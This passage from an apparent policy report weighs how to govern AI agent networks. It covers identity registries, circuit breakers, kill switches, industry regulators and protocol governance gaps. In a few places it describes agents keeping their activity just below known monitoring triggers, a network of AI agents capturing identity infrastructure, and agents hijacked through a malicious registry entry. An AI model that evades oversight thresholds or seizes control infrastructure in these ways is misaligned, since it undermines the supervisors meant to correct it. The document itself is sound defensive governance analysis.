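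MCP could adopt the IETF's recall petition and its randomly drawn nominating committee, which allows at most two members per employer, without adopting its slow procedures or delaying security fixes. Deciding who can join the committee or sign the petition would be harder. The IETF relies on meeting attendance, which takes time and is fairly hard to fake. If MCP counted accepted code changes instead, a company could use coding agents to qualify dozens of its staff in an afternoon.

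The case for supervision is harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened with a supervisor. An authority might have required banks, hospitals and large shops to use HTTPS by 2005, which could have created demand for cheap certificates ten years sooner. It could also have required internet providers to check DNSSEC signatures, which would have helped because neither providers nor domain owners wanted to adopt DNSSEC first. Both rules would have applied to organisations that run services, so the authority would not have needed to supervise the protocols or the IETF.

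The internet's record is therefore much better evidence against supervising protocols to keep them running than against imposing security duties on their users. TCP/IP cannot have an outage like TARGET's, because no central machine runs it. But unsupervised adoption left people exposed to known risks for years. Some of the internet's costliest attacks would have happened even with supervision. The Love Bug virus of 2000 and Mydoom in 2004 spread largely through email attachments that people opened, which a supervisor of TCP/IP could have done little about.

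### Would early regulation have chosen OSI?

Officials who regulate early may choose the wrong technology. In the 1980s the main alternative to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards from two international bodies, one made up largely of national telecommunications authorities. The European Community endorsed it, as did IBM and other large companies. A regulator in 1985 who wanted a respectable, carefully negotiated standard would very probably have chosen OSI.

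OSI failed in practice. Its committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions, and compromises between competing interests made the result very complicated. The IETF expected working software and revised its standards as people used them. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. Official requirements to use OSI in the United States and Europe gradually faded.

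This history is a strong reason not to require a particular agent protocol. The International Telecommunication Union, whose standards arm was one of the two bodies that developed OSI, has begun to develop standards for AI agents. A government that made those standards compulsory before developers had tried them could repeat the mistake. Bucknall and colleagues prefer the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose agent initiative works with protocols that industry already uses.

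But OSI is weaker evidence against regulation in general. Governments favoured it and TCP/IP won anyway, so the mistaken policy wasted money without stopping the better technology. The OSI work also produced X.509, the format that HTTPS certificates still use. A closed process was not the cause of OSI's failure. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message summarising the historian Andrew Russell's argument that OSI's governance was in an important sense more open than the internet's. The internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department.

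Regulators can reduce the danger by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For example, they could require banks' agents to verify a server's identity before sending it a payment, without specifying which protocol to use. If a regulator had instead made dynamic client registration compulsory when MCP recommended it in March 2025, it would have been enforcing a method that MCP had demoted by November.

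## Proposals for identity registries, circuit breakers and supervisors for agent networks

A rule that agents must verify each other's identity works only if someone registers those identities. In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Participants designed a registry that could trace an agent to the person or company behind it without naming that person or company in every transaction (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

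### How the workshop's identity registry would work

An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, would register the agent with a third party and receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the authorities find the owner. "Pairwise" suggests more privacy than a plate gives, because in login standards a pairwise identifier is different for each party that sees it. The Lisbon hotel and the airline would see different codes for the Manchester traveller's agent, so they could not link the traveller's purchases by comparing codes.

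The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, listing the AI models it uses, the tests they have undergone, the agent's provider and principal, what the agent may do, and who gave it that authority. Businesses would decide how much to check before dealing with an agent. The hotel might ignore identity when an agent reserves a restaurant table, confirm that an identifier exists when it books a £380 room, and ask for proof of authority when it books a £40,000 conference.

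A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow, including the link between identifiers and principals, and disclose it only under due process after an agent had caused harm. If an agent made 200 fake bookings, the hotel could take its identifier to court and ask for disclosure. The proposal does not specify which country's courts could order this when the hotel, the traveller and the escrow holder are in different countries. A lawyer would cost more than one lost night at £380, so the design suits large harms better than small ones.

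Hadfield and colleagues write that their proposal needs no new legislation or government body, and that companies could start with existing standards. They report no trial of the whole design and leave open who would run the registries. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that payment networks build global agent registries, with identity checks, reputation scores and fraud monitoring. Central banks already oversee some of those networks, so they would know the operators of any registries those networks built.

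Voluntary registration would do little against the attacks that Hadfield and colleagues use to argue for it. They cite a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and warn that future attacks may be harder to trace. But an agent can break into a company without identifying itself, so identity checks are more useful where it needs someone's cooperation, for example to open a bank account or rent AI chips. The proposal would allow stricter checks for such activities.

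Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* develops a similar idea around six "gates" through which agents reach the human economy: legal recognition, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Each gate could open only to agents with certain verified properties. The risk of opening one depends on which others are open, since an agent that can make payments is more dangerous if it can also earn money and rent computers. The framework is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, but a practical advantage is that banks and cloud companies already control several of the gates, and many of these companies already have supervisors.

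Strict checks at banks could push agents towards cryptocurrency, which is easier to use anonymously. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a person explicitly asks for them. That would restrain ordinary commercial agents, but not a modified model that a criminal runs on private machines.

### Would the registry be a single point of failure?

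A registry outage could lock agents out of transactions, depending on how businesses check identities. If the registry signs each agent's proof of identity, a hotel can verify the signature on its own computer without contacting the registry. Agents then need the registry mainly when their proofs expire. If proofs last 24 hours and agents renew them only when they run out, a two-hour outage would lock out about 8% of agents (2 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.08). If proofs lasted one hour, the same outage would lock out all of them. If agents renewed 24-hour proofs after 12 hours, an outage shorter than 12 hours would lock out no one.

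Longer-lasting proofs give a thief more time to use a stolen agent identity. Even after the registry revokes the identity, a hotel that doesn't check the registry live may accept the stolen proof for up to a day. A sensible rule would allow day-long proofs for hotel rooms but require a live check for a £5 million transfer. But then the registry would be a possible point of failure for the most valuable transactions.

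Live checks are also impractical for very short-lived agents. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds, less time than a message takes to cross the Atlantic. Such an agent would have to inherit a signed identity from the agent that created it.

Theft of the registry's signing key or escrow data would be worse than an outage, because restoring service would not undo the damage. A thief with the signing key could create convincing identities for fake agents, and one with the escrow data could connect years of transactions to real people. Hadfield and colleagues recognise the privacy risk of centralised registries but do not discuss outages or stolen signing keys. Having several registries would limit the damage from one outage, but if businesses accepted all of them, attackers could choose the one with the weakest checks.

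Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed both centralised and decentralised identity systems for agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central directory that ties each agent's cryptographic key to its owner's verified legal identity. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an entry to join the market. The earlier *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests decentralised identifiers, which owners control without a central authority.

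Decentralised identifiers would cope better with an outage than a central directory, but they prove only that an agent controls a certain key. Businesses would still depend on other companies to confirm who owns the agent. A central directory makes accountability easier, but it gives its operator the power to shut an agent out of the market by revoking its identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a network of AI agents, could capture such infrastructure and use it as a weapon.

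### Circuit breakers and their triggers

US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade with each other. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The two DeepMind papers together suggest these stages:

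| Stage | Response |
|---|---|
| Local slowdown | Raise fees or limit requests for the fastest agents or one part of the market |
| Temporary hold | Freeze a suspicious agent or transaction while software gathers evidence |
| Market-wide pause | Stop all non-essential agent activity |
| Restart | Resume fully once the cause is known and, if necessary, contained |

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes AI overseers that watch the market and refer suspicious activity to automated systems, which can impose temporary holds. Human experts would review only the most complex, unusual or serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues want software to act first because people would be too slow. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in US share prices.

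False alarms are a good reason for having several stages. Suppose software checks a market every minute and wrongly detects an emergency once in 100,000 checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the software would raise about five false alarms a year. If real emergencies occurred once every two years, that would be about ten false alarms for each real one. Slowing a few agents for ten minutes five times a year would be tolerable, but stopping the whole market that often would not.

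The operator of a market-wide pause would also have to decide in advance which activity is essential, because every owner would have a reason to call their own agent essential. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents register roles that limit what they may do. A hospital could register its blood-ordering agent as essential, which would let the agent keep ordering blood during a pause but not trade shares.

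Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold they know, and therefore recommend hidden and changing triggers, as in a financial audit. But businesses find it hard to prepare for a halt if they don't know what could cause it. An operator could publish the stages and their effects, keep the exact triggers secret, and let a supervisor inspect them.

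A circuit breaker works only if somebody can stop the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* assumes a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, whose operator can see and limit what agents do. MCP has no such operator. Anthropic could slow the tool calls that Claude makes, an x402 facilitator could hold the payments it handles, and a bank could freeze its customers' agents. None of them could pause the whole network, so a supervisor would have to coordinate many partial circuit breakers.

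Neither DeepMind paper tests a circuit breaker. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends pilots supervised by regulators, for instance with agents that manage a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Such pilots could measure how often a circuit breaker trips by mistake and how hard it is to restart afterwards, which theoretical work can't establish.

### Sarah Breeden's question about market-wide limits

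Breeden (2026) says in the speech *Agents of change* that the Bank of England's frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. Breeden also raises the possibility of circuit breakers, asking whether markets need guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden poses this as a research question about financial trading, not as a proposal for agent protocols. The Bank, the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bundesbank are experimenting with simulations of how agents' design affects herding, and Breeden suggests that this work could also explore such guardrails.

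A market-wide halt is more practical in share trading than in most agent activity, because much share trading goes through exchanges that can stop it. Breeden emphasises problems with agent payments that a kill switch would not solve: how users give consent, who pays for mistakes, and how to prevent AI firms and payment systems from developing incompatible protocols.

### How a kill switch could cause a crisis

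Davidovic and Tourpe accept the case for being able to interrupt agents before they make irreversible payments. But they warn that a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure, give attackers another target, or let someone shut down a service without authority. One halt could also set off others. They base this warning on a company's blog post about connected devices, so it is a reasonable engineering concern rather than a finding about payments.

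In a simple example of a cascade, three agent payment networks each handle 100 payments a second, and each has a breaker that trips at 120. If one network stops and its users switch evenly to the other two, each of those receives 150 payments a second and stops too. If the first network only slows to 70, each of the others receives 115 and keeps running. An attacker could start the same cascade without stealing any passwords by using thousands of agents to push one network over its limit.

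Davidovic and Tourpe prefer controls at several points in the payment process, with gradual responses, clear authority to use them and records of who did. They note that kill switches in algorithmic trading usually depend on regulated intermediaries and central control, which may be missing when agents work across many platforms.

Requiring approval from two of three organisations could protect a market-wide switch. If each has a 1% chance of losing control of its key to an attacker, the chance that the attacker obtains at least two keys is about 0.03%. Shared control could also be more reliable in an emergency. If each organisation responds within a minute 95% of the time, at least two of the three do so 99.3% of the time. These figures assume that the organisations fail independently, which would not be true if all three used the same login service.

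Stopping agents is also much safer if something else can take over their work, so a supervisor who requires a kill switch should also ask to see the fallback. Breeden asks whether one financial institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. For agents, the fallback might be a member of staff who can still order the blood by phone.

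### Industry bodies modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a similar body for AI companies. According to Thomas, Google published its own proposal in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for such a body in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC.

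Thomas describes these plans as being for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Thomas's own version doesn't cover agent protocols or agent registries. A company would have to join if it maintained a model whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. An agent registry trains no model, so it wouldn't meet this threshold however many agents it served. The only registry in Thomas's plan is a possible list of downloadable models that the government has cleared for use.

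The body could still affect the agent layer indirectly, because its members would probably include companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which make popular MCP hosts. A rule could require their products to verify a server before sending it money. But Thomas expects the board to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and a fake hotel is unlikely to count as one.

Some parts of the design would suit agent protocols better than its membership rule does. The supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response were inadequate. A supervisor with that power over MCP could have given its maintainers 90 days to propose safer ways for their libraries to start local programs. Thomas also wants member companies to elect the industry's representatives, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation gives each platinum member a seat. Independent directors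 would outnumber these elected representatives by two or three.

The method for choosing independent directors is less convincing. Each candidate would need majority support from the industry directors and, separately, from the sitting independent directors. On a board like FINRA's, which has ten industry members and 12 public ones, five industry directors could block any independent candidate. Thomas argues that the industry would respect independent directors chosen this way, but the method would also let companies keep out their most effective critics.

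Thomas supports the model by pointing out that Congress has used supervised industry bodies in futures trading, horse racing and the electricity grid as well as in brokerage. The grid is the best comparison for agent registries, because one operator's failure can spread to others through a shared network. Congress therefore knows how to create such bodies, but the precedents don't show that one would work for AI. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, but considers this unlikely.

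A separate supervisor for registries would probably cost too much. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. Twenty would cost $20 million a year, which is trivial for frontier AI companies but ten times the cost of running a registry with a $2 million annual budget. Giving the work to an existing supervisor would be cheaper.

### NIST's standards initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards but does not regulate companies. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three kinds of work:

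- helping industry to develop standards and strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols
- researching agents' security and identity

NIST asked for public comments on agent security by March and on agent identity by April, and planned meetings with particular sectors about what prevents them from adopting AI. It has also published staff posts on identity. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

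The initiative could make the workshop's registry easier to build, because registries need a common format for identities. But it does not give anyone the power to inspect a registry or order repairs. Its aims also include wider adoption and "cementing U.S. dominance", so it could end up promoting an insecure protocol whose spread a supervisor might want to slow.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, also contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. However, the definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directs. It would therefore not cover the actions of a thousand agents hijacked by a malicious registry entry, which a supervisor of registries would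 want to know about.

### What MCP and A2A cannot express

Better standards could give supervisors more useful information. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined whether five protocols let groups of agents make decisions under agreed rules. It scored each protocol on six capabilities, with two points for full support and one for partial support. MCP and A2A each scored one out of 12, and no protocol scored more than two.

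| Capability | MCP | A2A | Possible use to a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Knowing which agents took part |
| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Seeing whether agents challenged a mistake |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Limited |
| Recording dissent | Absent | Absent | Finding warnings that other agents overruled |
| Passing decisions to a person | Absent | Absent | Checking that someone could intervene |
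| Tamper-evident records | Partial | Absent | Reconstructing a failure |

Kang and Diponegoro give the example of five agents that must decide whether a computer system meets compliance rules. A2A can carry the agents' votes as ordinary messages, but it does not define what a vote is, how many are enough, or how to preserve an objection. Every company therefore has to invent its own format, and an auditor has to learn each one.

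The low scores are less serious than they seem. Kang and Diponegoro assess governance among agents, not supervision by a public authority, and they acknowledge that companies can build these functions on top of a protocol. Neither MCP nor A2A was meant for collective decisions, and HTTPS would score zero on the same test. However, the one point MCP scored rested partly on its sessions, which the July 2026 version removed.

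Tamper-evident records and a standard way to involve a person would be the most valuable additions for a supervisor. Kang and Diponegoro think that developers could add all six capabilities to A2A through its extension mechanism, but that MCP's design makes adding them to MCP awkward. An authority could ask the Agentic AI Foundation for a common record format, and then require banks to use it for agents that make payments, without having to supervise the protocol.

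### Has any authority proposed designating an agent protocol or registry?

Such a proposal does not appear in Breeden's speech, NIST's launch statement or the FINRA-style plans that Thomas describes, though another authority may have made one. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's call to designate major AI and cloud providers is close, but it concerns companies that supply banks, not the protocols or registries that the banks' agents use.

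UK regulators may already be able to oversee one registry. Kang and Diponegoro report that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers companies a registry for their agents in 15 of its cloud regions, as part of Bedrock AgentCore. The registry has a searchable catalogue, access controls and activity logs, but does not verify what agents can do. If the designated AWS company provides it to banks, the regulators could ask how many banks use it and whether their agents could work without it.

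New identity rules could make designation more urgent. Davidovic and Tourpe want regulators to consider "Know-Your-Agent" requirements, which would tie financial agents to legal entities, and *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. According to Breeden, the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. If the Treasury required every agent that makes payments to have a registered identity, a registry that businesses now treat as optional could become essential to every bank. The Treasury should therefore set rules for the registry's reliability and security before making registration compulsory.
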